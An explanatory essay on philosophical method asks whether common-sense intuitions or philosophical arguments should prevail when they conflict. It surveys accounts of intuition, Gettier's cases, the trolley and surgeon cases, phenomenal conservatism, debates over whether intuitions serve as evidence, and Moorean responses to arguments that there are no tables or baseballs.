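# Common-Sense Intuition and Philosophical Argument: Which to Trust When They Conflict

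## What intuition, common sense and philosophical argument are

Philosophers argue from premises to conclusions, and sometimes a conclusion contradicts what nearly everyone believes. They must then reject a premise, a step in the reasoning, or the common belief, and they have long disagreed about which. Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and G. E. Moore in the twentieth thought common sense could settle philosophical disputes. Immanuel Kant thought people appealed to it when they had run out of reasons, as van Woudenberg and Peels recount in their *Introduction* to a Cambridge handbook on common-sense philosophy.

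One philosophical argument concludes that there are no tables. Every table consists of a finite number of atoms. One atom is too few to make a table, and if a given number of atoms is too few, adding one more still leaves too few. It follows that no finite number of atoms is enough, so there are no tables. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) sets out a version for stones, and Grim, in *Taking Sorites Arguments Seriously*, reports that Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler concluded from such arguments that tables, stones and people do not exist. Nearly everyone else believes that there are tables.

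The three premises and the belief that tables exist form a paradox, because each seems true but they cannot all be true. To keep believing in tables, we must deny a premise, presumably the third. But then it seems that at some exact number of atoms, adding one more produces a table, which also sounds absurd.

### Belief, inclination or seeming

The third premise is a good example of what philosophers call an intuition. Nobody has tested it by experiment, but it seems true when people think about it. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state an intuition is.

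The simplest account is that an intuition is a belief. The American metaphysician David Lewis wrote that "our 'intuitions' are simply opinions", some firmer than others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) explains, this account needs no new kind of mental state, and people do mostly believe what they find intuitive. Some psychologists and philosophers add that the belief must come without conscious inference. This definition is still too broad, because people also form beliefs without conscious inference when they see that it is raining or remember where the car is.

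A more serious problem for the belief account is that a person can have an intuition without the matching belief, or the belief without the intuition. The naive comprehension axiom, an attractive principle about sets, states that for every condition there is a set containing exactly the things that meet it. Let R be the set of all things that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition, so it is not a member. If it is not a member, it meets the condition, so it is. This paradox shows that no such set can exist, so the axiom is false. The philosopher George Bealer does not believe the axiom, yet he reports that it still seems true whenever he considers it. Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, says that he believes there is no largest prime number because he learned Euclid's proof, but that he has never had the intuition that there is none.

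The Müller-Lyer illusion is a parallel case in perception. It is a drawing of two equal lines with arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other, and one line looks longer. After measuring them, you will believe they are equal, but one will still look longer. Michael Huemer, in *Moral Knowledge* (2005), a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism*, adds that measuring also relies on an appearance, since the lines look equal when we hold the ruler against them. We trust the measurement because that appearance is the stronger of the two. The illusion also gives people who trust intuition a reason for caution, because a seeming can last a lifetime and be wrong the whole time.

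Peter van Inwagen, another metaphysician, suggested that some intuitions are tendencies that make a belief attractive without making us accept it. This accounts for the solved paradox, since one can be drawn to a claim and still reject it. But the suggestion is too broad, because you may be disposed to believe that there is a dog behind you, in the sense that you would believe it if you turned round, without having an intuition that there is. Ernest Sosa therefore proposed that an intuition is a disposition to believe something merely on the basis of understanding it. Bealer objects that people have such dispositions all the time. Someone driving home in heavy traffic is still disposed to accept the comprehension axiom, even though nothing about sets seems true or false to them at that moment.

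Bealer holds that an intuition is a distinct conscious state, a seeming. For example, one of De Morgan's laws states that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "either not A or not B". At first, this seems neither true nor false to many people, but after a moment's thought it seems true. Huemer similarly defines an intuition as a state in which something seems to someone to be so, where the seeming does not depend on inference from other beliefs and results from thinking rather than perceiving, remembering or introspecting.

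Chudnoff (2011), in *What Intuitions Are Like*, tries to describe the experience of having an intuition. He imagines a man wondering whether every diameter of a circle is a line of symmetry. The man pictures a circle and some diameters, and thinks of folding the circle so that the halves coincide. Suddenly it appears to him that the claim is true. According to Chudnoff, he also seems to be aware of what makes it true, which is what circles and diameters are, much as someone looking at a red car seems to see its redness. A bare inclination to believe lacks this apparent awareness. The description fits geometry very well, but it fits the premise about atoms and tables less well, since there is little to picture. Chudnoff allows that the awareness can be obscure.

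Timothy Williamson, who favours the belief and disposition accounts, says he is "aware of no intellectual seeming beyond my conscious inclination" to believe. When he considers the comprehension axiom, he feels drawn to it but resists because he knows better. Chudnoff replies that an unconscious inclination can't be Bealer's intuition, which is conscious, and that Bealer ought to notice a conscious inclination but finds none. Bengson adds the case of a scientist who has read decisive evidence against his own theory and still feels inclined to believe it, only because it is dear to him. The theory no longer seems true to him, so he has the inclination without the intuition.

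Bengson's scientist is a counterexample to the plain disposition account but not to Sosa's, because the scientist's inclination comes from attachment rather than from understanding the theory. The rest of the dispute depends on introspection, and people report different things when they introspect. But whether to trust intuition over argument doesn't depend on how the dispute is resolved. Van Inwagen, Williamson and Bealer all allow that a claim can still attract someone who has stopped believing it. An intuition, then, is a state in which a proposition seems true to someone when they consider it, without inference from other beliefs, even if they disbelieve it.

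### Common sense, cases, principles and hunches

In everyday speech "intuition" covers a good deal more, and four things in particular tend to run together.

Common-sense beliefs are those that nearly everyone holds before doing any philosophy, such as that there are tables or that people know where they live. Reid also required that denying the belief be absurd, that the belief not rest on scientific investigation, and that people rely on it in practices they cannot avoid. Van Woudenberg and Peels point out that the ancient Greek belief in Zeus as the highest god was popular but fails this test, while the belief that the people we talk to have intelligence passes.

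Many common-sense beliefs are not intuitions. Everyone knows that a goldfish out of water will die, but Bengson observes that few would claim to know it by intuition. Bedke similarly argues in *Intuitionism in Ethics* that although it is obvious that a heavy object falls when you drop it, understanding that claim is not enough to justify believing it. Some intuitions also have nothing to do with common sense. Bengson gives the example, adapted from a true story, of the mathematician Ramanujan seeing at once that 1729, the number of a taxi, is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³).

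The belief in tables, strictly speaking, belongs with the goldfish. People see tables and bump into them. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Common Sense and Philosophical Method*, David Wallace, a defender of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, answers the claim that nothing exists in this spirit: there is a book on his shelf, so something exists, and intuition does not come into it. He suspects a bait and switch when philosophers move from common sense, meaning everyday knowledge, to "common-sense intuitions", which include such things as the feeling that one is not moving very fast. (The Earth carries everyone round the Sun at about thirty kilometres per second.)

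Wallace is right that doubts about intuition do not automatically extend to the belief that tables exist, but they can still weaken the case for it. Philosophers who deny that there are tables typically agree that there are atoms arranged in the shape of one, and they expect everything to look and feel just as it does. Looking harder will therefore not settle the dispute. The two sides disagree about a general claim, about when atoms make up a further object, and people do rely on what seems true when they judge claims like that.

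Case judgments are verdicts about one particular situation, real or imagined. For example, most people judge that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs, and that someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock does not know the time. People also have intuitions about general principles, which are claims about all situations of some kind. Examples include the principles that when one thing is better than another, and that other is better than a third, the first is also better than the third; that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time; and that a heap of sand is still a heap after losing one grain. A general principle can seem intuitive and still be false, as the comprehension axiom turned out to be, and the principle about heaps leads to a paradox.

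Experts also have practised hunches. Research on decision-making in the field has found that experienced neonatal nurses sense that an infant has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and that firefighters sense the course a fire will take, without consciously weighing the evidence. Strong chess players find good moves in the same way. These hunches arrive as suddenly as philosophical intuitions do, but they concern particular facts, come from long practice, and can soon be checked against a blood test or the result of a game. Judgments about imaginary surgeons can't be checked this way. A nurse's success is therefore weak evidence that such judgments deserve trust.

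### What argument adds

A philosopher who argues rigorously states the premises openly, so that others can attack them one at a time. The steps from premises to conclusion are valid, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. In Huemer's example, "Socrates is a man" and "All men are inconsiderate" entail that Socrates is inconsiderate, whether or not all men really are. A valid argument shows only that one cannot consistently accept its premises and deny its conclusion. A reader who is sure that tables exist can therefore accept that the argument against tables is valid and conclude that at least one of its premises is false.

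Precise definitions can show that a conflict was only apparent. Someone who opens the fridge and says "there's no beer" means only that there is none in the fridge. Some philosophers who deny that there are tables or statues suggest that ordinary talk of such things is similarly loose, so their denial contradicts nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on ordinary objects gives the usual objection that the person at the fridge, if asked whether there is no beer anywhere in the world, will readily explain what they meant, whereas people asked whether there are literally statues still say yes.

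Argument and intuition become hard to separate when philosophers search for counterexamples. Reid held that nobody is to blame for what they could not prevent. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who does something entirely of his own accord. Unknown to Jones, someone would have made him do it if he had decided otherwise. Jones could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems responsible for it. If that judgment is right, Reid's principle is false. Van Woudenberg and Peels remark that each side of this dispute has a common-sense intuition in its favor, one about Jones and one about responsibility in general.

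In an interview reprinted by Daily Nous, Guy Longworth, a philosopher at Warwick, attributes clashes like this to a difference between ordinary judgment and philosophical theory. Ordinary judgment, he says, is sensitive to an indefinite number of differences among cases, while philosophers want general theories and so gloss over those differences. He thinks there is no general answer to whether the judgment or the theory should give way.

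Philosophers also rely on intuition when they argue. Huemer points out that an argument has no force for someone to whom its premises do not seem true, or do not seem to support the conclusion. For example, the only support for the premise that adding one atom never turns something into a table is that it seems right. So when intuition conflicts with argument, the conflict is usually between different kinds of intuition, and logic shows that they cannot all be true. In some cases, though, the argument has experimental support. It seems obvious that velocities add up, so that a passenger walking forward through a train moves at the train's speed plus walking speed. Einstein's special theory of relativity entails that this is not strictly true, and physicists have experimental evidence for the theory.

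### Reliability, credence and stubbornness

The reliability of a source is the proportion of its verdicts, on questions of a given kind, that are true. A nurse who is right about 90 infants out of 100 has a reliability of 0.9 on that kind of question, but may be more or less reliable on questions about sets. The reliability of philosophical intuitions is hard to measure, because nobody can check by looking whether an imaginary person has knowledge. Paradoxes set an upper limit. If four claims cannot all be true, at least one is false, so someone who finds all four intuitive is right about at most three quarters of them. This limit applies only to the claims in the paradox, though, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on intuition notes, most of a person's intuitions do not conflict with one another.

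Credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 that there are tables, and also a credence of 0.99 in each of the three premises of the argument that there are none. The rules of probability then require a credence of at least 0.97 that all three premises are true. But the premises together entail that there are no tables, so that credence can be at most 0.01. At least one of the original credences has to change, and the rules of probability do not determine which.

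*Lewis's Philosophical Method* points out that people's actual credences can also differ from the ones it would be rational for them to have. A belief may be hard to give up but not rational to keep, like the scientist's belief in his refuted theory. A rational belief may also be easy to give up. Nolan knows that none of his colleagues is a specialist on Kierkegaard, but a few minutes of searching the internet could change his mind. Lewis deliberately combined actual and rational credence when he wrote that a theory which disagrees with too much of what we thought before "cannot gain, and it cannot deserve, credence". Stubbornness would be enough to stop a theory from gaining credence, since that is a matter of psychology. The claim that the theory cannot deserve credence needs a reason, and Lewis's was that theorists of limited powers should be modest about what they could achieve by starting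 afresh.

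## How judgments about cases serve as evidence

Philosophers often test a general principle by working out what it implies about a particular case and comparing that with how people judge the case. They call this the method of cases.

### Ten coins and five patients

In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer each defended a version of the theory that someone knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Gettier (1963) argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that these three conditions are not enough for knowledge.

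Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either fact. So his conclusion is true, and he believes it. To show that Smith is also justified, Gettier assumes that people can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones. He also assumes that if someone correctly deduces something from a justified belief, they are justified in believing that too.

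The theory therefore implies that Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The great majority of philosophers judge that he does not. If they are right, the theory is false, because a theory of what knowledge is must hold in every case.

A defender of the theory could accept the judgment about Smith and reject the assumption that deduction carries justification over to the conclusion. If Smith's justification does not carry over, the theory no longer implies that he knows his conclusion. But this reply helps little with the stopped clock, because someone who reads the time off it makes no conscious deduction from a false belief.

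Act utilitarianism is the theory that an action is right if and only if it maximizes well-being. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, describes a superb surgeon with five patients who will die without organ transplants. A healthy young man who comes in for a check-up is a match for all five, but he refuses to give up his organs. Everybody to whom Thomson put the case said that the surgeon may not operate without his consent. Act utilitarianism seems to imply that the surgeon must operate, since one person would die instead of five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the case as a counterexample to the theory and adds that the surgeon acts in secret. This blocks the reply that well-being would fall because people would stop going to the doctor.

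The method works the same way in the philosophy of science. One theory held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from true premises that include a law of nature. But one can deduce how tall a flagpole is from the length of its shadow, the height of the sun and the laws of optics, and the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

Smith's coins persuaded most philosophers to give up the theory that justified true belief is enough for knowledge. The surgeon did not have that effect on utilitarians, many of whom bite the bullet, which means that they keep the principle and accept its counterintuitive consequence. One likely reason for the difference is that utilitarians think their principle has support of its own, for example from the thought that everyone's well-being matters equally. The theory about knowledge had little to recommend it apart from its fit with cases. (Philosophers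 who adjust principles and case judgments to each other until they cohere are seeking what they call reflective equilibrium.)

### Why a seeming might count as a reason

Gettier's refutation is only as good as the judgment that Smith lacks knowledge. Michael Huemer's answer to why anyone should trust such a judgment is a principle he calls phenomenal conservatism, and with it one can set out the case for trusting it as an argument:

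1. If it seems to someone that p, then, in the absence of defeaters, they thereby have at least some justification for believing that p.
2. It seems to the reader that Smith's true belief about the ten coins is not knowledge.
3. The reader has no defeater for this.
4. So the reader has at least some justification for believing that it is not knowledge.

Here p stands for any proposition, and a defeater is a reason to think that p is false or to distrust the seeming. Huemer holds that defeaters must themselves rest on appearances, as the measurement of the Müller-Lyer lines did. Before 1963 it seemed to many philosophers that knowledge is justified true belief, so by the same principle they had some justification for believing it. When a judgment about a case conflicts with a theory that also seems true, phenomenal conservatism gives some justification for each but doesn't determine which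 is stronger.

The first premise is the one in dispute. Huemer supports it with a self-defeat argument, which the blog post *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument* (2010) quotes from a seminar handout. Almost all beliefs are based on appearances, with exceptions such as faith and self-deception. A belief is justified only if what it is based on can justify beliefs. So if appearances never justify beliefs, hardly any beliefs are justified. Someone who believes that appearances never justify anything presumably does so because an argument for it seemed right to them, so their own belief is based on an appearance. As Huemer puts it in *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism* (2007), the view of those who deny his principle cannot be both true and justified.

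I think it is fair to say this works against people who reject all appearances, but there are few such people.

A more typical critic trusts perception and simple logic but distrusts judgments about hypothetical cases, such as those involving surgeons. This position is not self-defeating as long as the critic's own argument relies only on the kinds of appearances the critic trusts. To answer it, Huemer must also claim that there is no relevant difference between the appearances the critic trusts and those the critic distrusts.

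The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* lists objections about crazy appearances and tainted sources. Suppose a collector wants a painting to be a Vermeer so badly that it looks like one to him. If he is unaware that his wish is affecting how it looks, phenomenal conservatism implies that he has some justification for believing it is a Vermeer, which many people would find too generous. But this objection is another judgment about a case, as is most of the support for the principle. That is why the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that principles of this kind cannot provide an independent defence of intuition.

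George Bealer used this dependence to argue against those who reject intuition. Any argument that intuitions don't justify beliefs needs a premise about what justification requires. Nobody can see or remember what justification requires, and philosophers defend such premises by appealing to what seems right. If the argument's conclusion were true, nobody would have a good reason to accept that premise.

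In 1977 Gilbert Harman argued that your psychology alone can explain why you judge that the surgeon may not operate, and that whether operating is really wrong seems irrelevant to the explanation. He concluded that the judgment is not evidence for or against any moral theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's reconstruction, the argument assumes that, apart from facts about your own mind, you are justified in believing only what helps to explain your mental states. But that assumption, even if true, would not help to explain anyone's mental states, so by its own standard nobody is justified in believing it. Philosophers have since restated the argument with more plausible assumptions.

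Bealer's charge doesn't show that the argument it targets is unsound, because an argument can be sound even if, by its own standards, nobody could justifiably believe its premises. The charge also doesn't apply to someone who rejects only moral intuitions and defends that position with intuitions about justification.

### Checking intuition against something else

Robert Cummins argued that philosophers should dismiss intuition as "epistemologically valueless". He held that we are justified in trusting a source of evidence only if we have independent justification for believing it reliable. Before trusting a new telescope, for example, we can point it at a distant tower and then walk over to see whether the tower looks as the telescope showed it. Cummins argued that we have no such independent justification for trusting intuition.

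The second premise is plausible for the cases that matter here. We could not tell whether Smith has knowledge by looking at him, and no observation of the surgeon would show us whether he may operate.

Critics usually reply by challenging the first premise. If intuition must be checked against some other source, that source must be checked against a third, and so on. For example, you can check your memory of last Tuesday against a diary, but then you rely on your eyesight and on remembering that you kept the diary honestly. Either no source passes Cummins's test, in which case nobody is justified in believing anything, or we may trust some sources without checking them first. In the second case, Cummins has to explain why intuition is not one of them.

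This defeats the requirement as Cummins stated it, but intuition still has less support than sight. People can check sight against touch, and most of the predictions they make from what they see come true. The main way to check an intuition about Smith is to see whether other people share it. Bealer calls the agreement about simple cases "one of the most impressive general facts about human cognition". Agreement is some evidence, though people would also agree if they all made the same mistake. A critic can therefore drop the demand for calibration and look for evidence that intuitions are unreliable, such as differences between cultures in judgments about Gettier's cases, or mental shortcuts that produce false counterexamples.

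How hard it is to check an intuition also depends on what it is meant to be evidence about. Stich and Tobia, in *Intuition and Its Critics*, compare philosophers with linguists, who ask speakers whether a sentence sounds grammatical. Linguists treat the answers as evidence about the rules in the speaker's own mind, because those rules help produce the answers. In the same way, someone who has the concept of knowledge tends to apply it to some cases and not others, so their verdicts are evidence about their concept. It is much less clear how their verdicts could be reliably linked to facts about what knowledge is, or about what is right, independently of anyone's concepts. Stich and Tobia do not think this puzzle alone is a compelling reason to doubt intuition, since perception was just as mysterious for most of history.

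Studying concepts is therefore easier to defend, but it can leave the original question unanswered. A utilitarian may agree that the surgeon's operation falls outside most people's concept of a permissible act, but that doesn't settle the utilitarian's question, which is whether the surgeon should operate.

### Whether philosophers use intuitions as evidence

Some philosophers think this debate rests on a mistaken description of what they do. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch examined how well-known thought experiments first appeared in print. Horvath (2022), who largely agrees with them, reports in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* that Cappelen and Deutsch found few signs of authors using intuitions as crucial evidence and many of authors arguing for their verdicts.

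Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, states the denial more exactly. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, and many people's first impulse is to refuse to plug in. Herok denies that ethicists argue that you should not plug in *because* it is intuitive that you should not. He accepts that philosophers use premises that happen to be intuitive, but he compares this to their using premises formulated by carbon-based life forms, where nobody thinks the carbon is part of the evidence. He also accepts that an intuition can be evidence for something other than its own content. The impulse to refuse, for example, is evidence against the psychological theory that pleasure is all that motivates us.

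He is talking about the reasons philosophers give in public, which can differ from what persuades them in private. William Lycan, for example, has written that he would not bet even ten dollars on a doctrine he would "kill and die for" in his publications.

In his doctoral thesis, *Biting the bullet*, Herok (2023) adds an argument based on the conclusions ethicists reach. Michael Tooley defended infanticide, and David Benatar argued that coming into existence is a harm. Herok asks why philosophers would reach such counterintuitive conclusions if they treated intuitions as evidence. One answer is that evidence can be outweighed, just as a jury may treat an eyewitness's testimony as evidence and still acquit. Herok considers eight ways to reconcile dismissing intuitions with relying on them, and argues that none fits the three authors he studies in detail, Tooley, Benatar and John Taurek. But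 philosophers famous for shocking conclusions are the least likely to defer to intuition, so they are weak evidence about ethicists in general.

Stich and Tobia object that Cappelen mistakenly took intuitions to have a special, almost unshakeable authority, so that an author who gave any argument for a verdict could not be relying on intuition. Defenders and critics of intuition usually don't believe it has such authority. Authors may also have other reasons to argue for something they already find obvious, such as getting the paper published.

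Surveys of philosophers do not settle the matter. Horvath cites one from 2011 in which fewer than 30 per cent agreed that intuitions are essential to justification in philosophy, but he notes that what philosophers report about their methods may differ from what they do.

### The reasons Gettier gives

The word "intuition" does not occur in Gettier's paper. About the ten coins, Gettier writes that "it is equally clear that Smith does not know" the proposition, which sounds like a report of how things seem, but he gives a reason in the same sentence. The proposition is true because of the number of coins in Smith's own pocket. Smith does not know that number, and he bases his belief on the coins of a man he wrongly expects to get the job.

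In Gettier's second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car turns out to be rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Gettier says that Smith doesn't know the claim he inferred. He adds no reason introduced by "for", but he has just remarked that the place is right "by the sheerest coincidence". Horvath reads this remark as a brief argument that Smith lacks knowledge because his belief is true by luck. Cekiera (2024), in *Intuition as a Source of Evidence in Philosophy*, sides with the more common reading, on which Gettier gives no further evidence for his verdicts. That reading is hard to reconcile with the sentence about the coins in the first case, where Gettier does seem to give a reason.

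Still, Gettier's reasons don't make a complete argument without something to connect them to the verdict, perhaps the principle that nobody knows a thing they have inferred from a false belief. Gettier doesn't state such a principle, and this one looks false. Suppose a teacher needs at least twenty children for a trip. She counts thirty-one and infers that she has enough. She has miscounted, and there are thirty. Her conclusion rests on a false belief, but surely she knows that she has enough.

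Another possible explanation is that knowledge excludes luck, but this requires specifying which kind of luck. The teacher was not lucky in the way Smith was, and it is difficult to state the difference without mentioning who has knowledge. Philosophers have written hundreds of papers and books on the problem. They mostly agree about Smith but disagree about the explanation, so no single explanation can have convinced them all.

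Horvath replies that anyone who suggests such arguments ultimately rest on intuition has conceded that the case judgment does not rest on it directly. He adds that nobody has traced the arguments far enough back to show that they must end in intuitions. Whether the judgment rests on intuition directly matters a great deal to experimenters, who have mostly tested judgments about cases and not the principles behind them, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to trust intuition over argument. If the principle that knowledge excludes luck is believable only because it seems true, then even on Horvath's reading the case judgment still rests on intuition indirectly.

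People's verdicts about cases respond to arguments, at least when the arguments are decent. Horvath describes an experiment by Tomasz Wysocki, published in 2017, in which people read a stopped-clock story together with an argument for or against saying that the person in it has knowledge. Neither argument had a significant effect, but the argument in favour was poor because it appealed only to how useful the person's belief was. Horvath and Alex Wiegmann repeated the experiment and got the same result, then substituted a better argument and found a clear effect. In a further experiment with three stories, written as dialogues between friends, the arguments again shifted people's judgments.

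### Two middle positions, and some advice

In *If Philosophers Aren't Using Intuitions as Evidence, What Are They Doing?*, Andow suggests that when philosophers describe cases and mention what people find natural to say about them, they may only be explaining their ideas. He imagines someone who wants to share her philosophical thoughts but not to persuade anybody. She would still do these things, because she needs common ground to make herself understood. Andow claims only that this account is available to those who deny that intuitions serve as evidence, not that it is the best one.

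This account plausibly describes many introductions and seminar discussions, but it fits Gettier badly. He says at the start that he will argue that the theory is false, and he concludes that his two examples show that it is.

Cekiera's proposal fits better. He says that the evidence is the content of the intuition (here, that Smith does not know), and that the state of having the intuition is the source of the evidence. If you claim that a table is not empty, your evidence may be that there is a laptop on it. That is a fact about the table, not about you, but you have this evidence because you see the laptop. The proposal answers Timothy Williamson's worry that philosophers can learn little about anything else if their evidence consists of facts about their own minds.

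Cekiera also borrows a distinction between what makes a belief justified and what one can show others in its support. A man on trial for a crime he did not commit doesn't need an alibi to be justified in believing himself innocent, but he does need something to show the court. Gettier's remarks about whose coins make the proposition true may partly be support of the kind one shows to others. If so, Herok could be right about how philosophers support their verdicts in print, while Cekiera is right about why they believe them. We need to know both the support they offer and why they believe a verdict to decide how far to trust it.

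Horvath recommends that philosophers argue for nearly all their judgments about cases, even strongly intuitive ones, except perhaps those that everyone in a debate already accepts. Opponents can respond to stated reasons, whereas a clash of bare intuitions often ends in stalemate. He adds that academics should generally give readers reasons for nontrivial claims, and that philosophers are trained to argue.

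The advice is good unless it becomes a rule that a verdict is worth no more than the best argument for it. Thomson's paper shows that a verdict can remain credible when an argument for it fails. She considers the explanation that the surgeon may not operate because killing one person is worse than letting five die. Then she imagines a bystander who can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. The bystander would also be killing one instead of letting five die, yet Thomson thinks he may turn the trolley.

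She next considers the idea that the surgeon would be using the young man merely as a means. To test this, she imagines that the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will miss them only because the one man's body stops it. The bystander now needs the one man just as the surgeon needs the young man. Thomson judges that the bystander may still turn the trolley, and here she gives a reason: an extra bit of track can hardly make a major moral difference. She admits that some people feel more uncomfortable about this version.

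Two explanations of the verdict about the surgeon have now failed, each because of a judgment about another case. Thomson is no less sure of the verdict, and it is hard to see why she should be, since neither failure was a reason to think that the surgeon may operate.

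## Whether common sense outweighs a philosopher's premises

Thomson kept her verdict about the surgeon although she had no satisfactory explanation of it. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore was just as firm about more ordinary beliefs, such as his belief that he had hands, and he doubted that any philosophical argument against them could succeed.

### Moore's hands and Moore's pencil

In *Proof of an External World* (a 1939 lecture, reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers*, 1962), Moore held up his hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that there are things outside our minds. He thought no proof could be more rigorous, because its premise differed from its conclusion, he knew the premise to be true, and the conclusion followed. He said people accept such proofs all the time. If someone doubts that a page contains three misprints, you can settle the matter by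 pointing to them. He admitted that he could not prove the premise, since he would first have to prove he was not dreaming, but he held that he could know things he could not prove.

Many readers take Moore's lecture as an answer to the sceptic, who holds that nobody knows anything about the external world. Read that way, it seems circular, because anyone who doubts that there is an external world will also doubt that Moore has hands. Doulas (2026), in *Moore's Fourth Condition*, argues that Moore was instead arguing against a kind of idealism, roughly the view that there are no material things. Doulas also found lecture notes from 1938–39 in which Moore considered a condition against circularity, that one must know the premise independently of the conclusion. Moore decided that this would exclude some good everyday proofs and still not capture what is wrong with circular ones, and he never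 found a better condition.

His best reply to the sceptic is in another paper, "Four Forms of Scepticism", where he discusses Bertrand Russell's view that nobody knows for certain that the thing in front of them is a pencil. According to Moore, this view rests on four assumptions:

1. I do not know immediately that this is a pencil.
2. It does not follow logically from anything that I do know immediately.
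3. If so, my belief must rest on an argument from analogy or from past experience.
4. A belief that rests on such an argument cannot be certain knowledge.

Moore agreed with the first three and was inclined to dispute the fourth. But he felt more certain that he knew it was a pencil than he felt of any of the four, and he thought this was rational. Philosophers now call it a Moorean argument when someone rejects an argument because its conclusion is less credible than the denial of one of its premises.

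In *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925), Moore listed some truisms about himself and his body and claimed that very many human beings had often known the corresponding truisms about themselves. Vanrie, in *What we all know*, considers this appeal to a community central. On Vanrie's reading, Moore was reminding idealists and sceptics that they share with everyone else a settled understanding of what such statements mean, and that they cannot abandon it when they philosophize. Most later philosophers have instead taken from Moore the comparison between how certain we are of common sense and how certain we are of a philosopher's premises.

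Reid called the principles of common sense "older, and of more authority, than Philosophy", and argued that philosophy rests on them and would collapse without them. For example, a philosopher who argues that memory is never reliable has to rely on memory to keep track of the argument's earlier steps. But this defence covers only beliefs that people depend on when they argue, so it does not protect the belief that tables exist, which a philosopher can argue against without relying on it.

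*Common Sense as Evidence* (Kelly 2008) collects some recent statements of the same attitude. David Lewis wrote that one comes to philosophy "already endowed with a stock of opinions", and that philosophy's business is not to undermine or justify them to any great extent. Kit Fine spoke of "this age of post-Moorean modesty", in which many doubt that philosophical arguments could undermine ordinary beliefs. William Lycan allowed that science can correct common sense, but thought metaphysics and philosophical "intuition" "can only throw spitballs".

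### The arithmetic of three premises

Trenton Merricks is one of the philosophers who deny that there are tables. One of his arguments, in simplified form, concerns a baseball that seems to break a window:

1. The atoms arranged in the shape of a baseball are enough, acting together, to break the window.
2. If they are enough, nothing else breaks it as well.
3. If there were a baseball in addition to those atoms, it would break the window as well.

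Merricks holds that one thing cannot be identical with trillions of things, so a baseball would have to be something in addition to its atoms. He denies that there is any such additional thing and concludes that there are no baseballs. Similar reasoning rules out tables.

Let someone's doubt about a premise be 1 minus their credence in it. If there are baseballs, at least one of the premises is false. A coherent person's credence that at least one premise is false must therefore be no lower than their credence that there are baseballs. It also can't be higher than the sum of their doubts about the three premises. So

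doubt₁ + doubt₂ + doubt₃ ≥ credence that there are baseballs.

If someone's credence that baseballs exist is 0.999, their doubts about the three premises must add up to at least 0.999, so they must have a doubt of at least 0.333 about one or more of them. That is a lot of doubt about a premise that sounds right, but they need not call any premise false. If they spread the doubt evenly, they will have a credence of about 0.667 in each premise and still be nearly certain that at least one is false. So a Moorean can reject an argument without being able to say which premise is false.

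By the same inequality, someone with a credence of 0.99 in each premise can have a credence of at most 0.03 that baseballs exist. That person is as coherent as someone who is sure that baseballs exist.

The advice to follow the argument where it leads therefore does not help much. Merricks starts from the three premises and concludes that baseballs do not exist, but one could equally start from premises 1 and 3 and the existence of baseballs, and conclude that premise 2 is false.

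To break the tie, Moore needs a rule about which belief to keep, and the obvious rule is to keep the more plausible one. In *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, Rinard considers three things "plausible" could mean. If it means how a claim strikes people before they think it over, the rule is wrong. At first, the claim that there are more positive whole numbers than even ones seems more obvious than the claim that two sets are the same size whenever their members can be paired off. After reflection, though, one should keep the claim about pairing. If "plausible" means how a claim seems after careful thought, the sceptic also follows the rule, because her premises then seem more plausible to her. And if it means how much a claim deserves belief, the rule amounts to saying that we should keep the belief we should keep.

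Rinard has shown that the rule gives no independent reason for siding with common sense, though common sense may still deserve belief. Moore seems to have noticed the difficulty, because he ended his discussion of Russell by asking how to decide which of two things it is rational to be more certain of.

### Where everyone has to start

Reid also argued that the burden of proof falls on those who deny free will. People are convinced that they act freely before they do any philosophy, and he said that this conviction has "a right of ancient possession", like a family's right to land it has long occupied. If those who deny free will fail to prove their case, those who believe in it need not prove anything.

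Isaac Levi and Gilbert Harman, neither of them a common-sense philosopher, have defended a principle that supports Reid. They hold that people need a reason to change a belief but not to keep one. Everyone begins philosophy with some beliefs, and the reasons for each later change can only come from what the person already accepts at that point. People are therefore entitled to keep a starting belief until they find a reason against it. Even Descartes, who tried to start afresh by setting aside everything he could doubt, gave ordinary reasons for doing so, such as that his senses had sometimes deceived him and that he had vivid dreams.

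This argument doesn't assume that our initial beliefs are any good. Levi thought poorly of where beliefs come from and cared only that changes to them be improvements. So the argument also protects an eccentric person's initial beliefs, whether or not other people share them.

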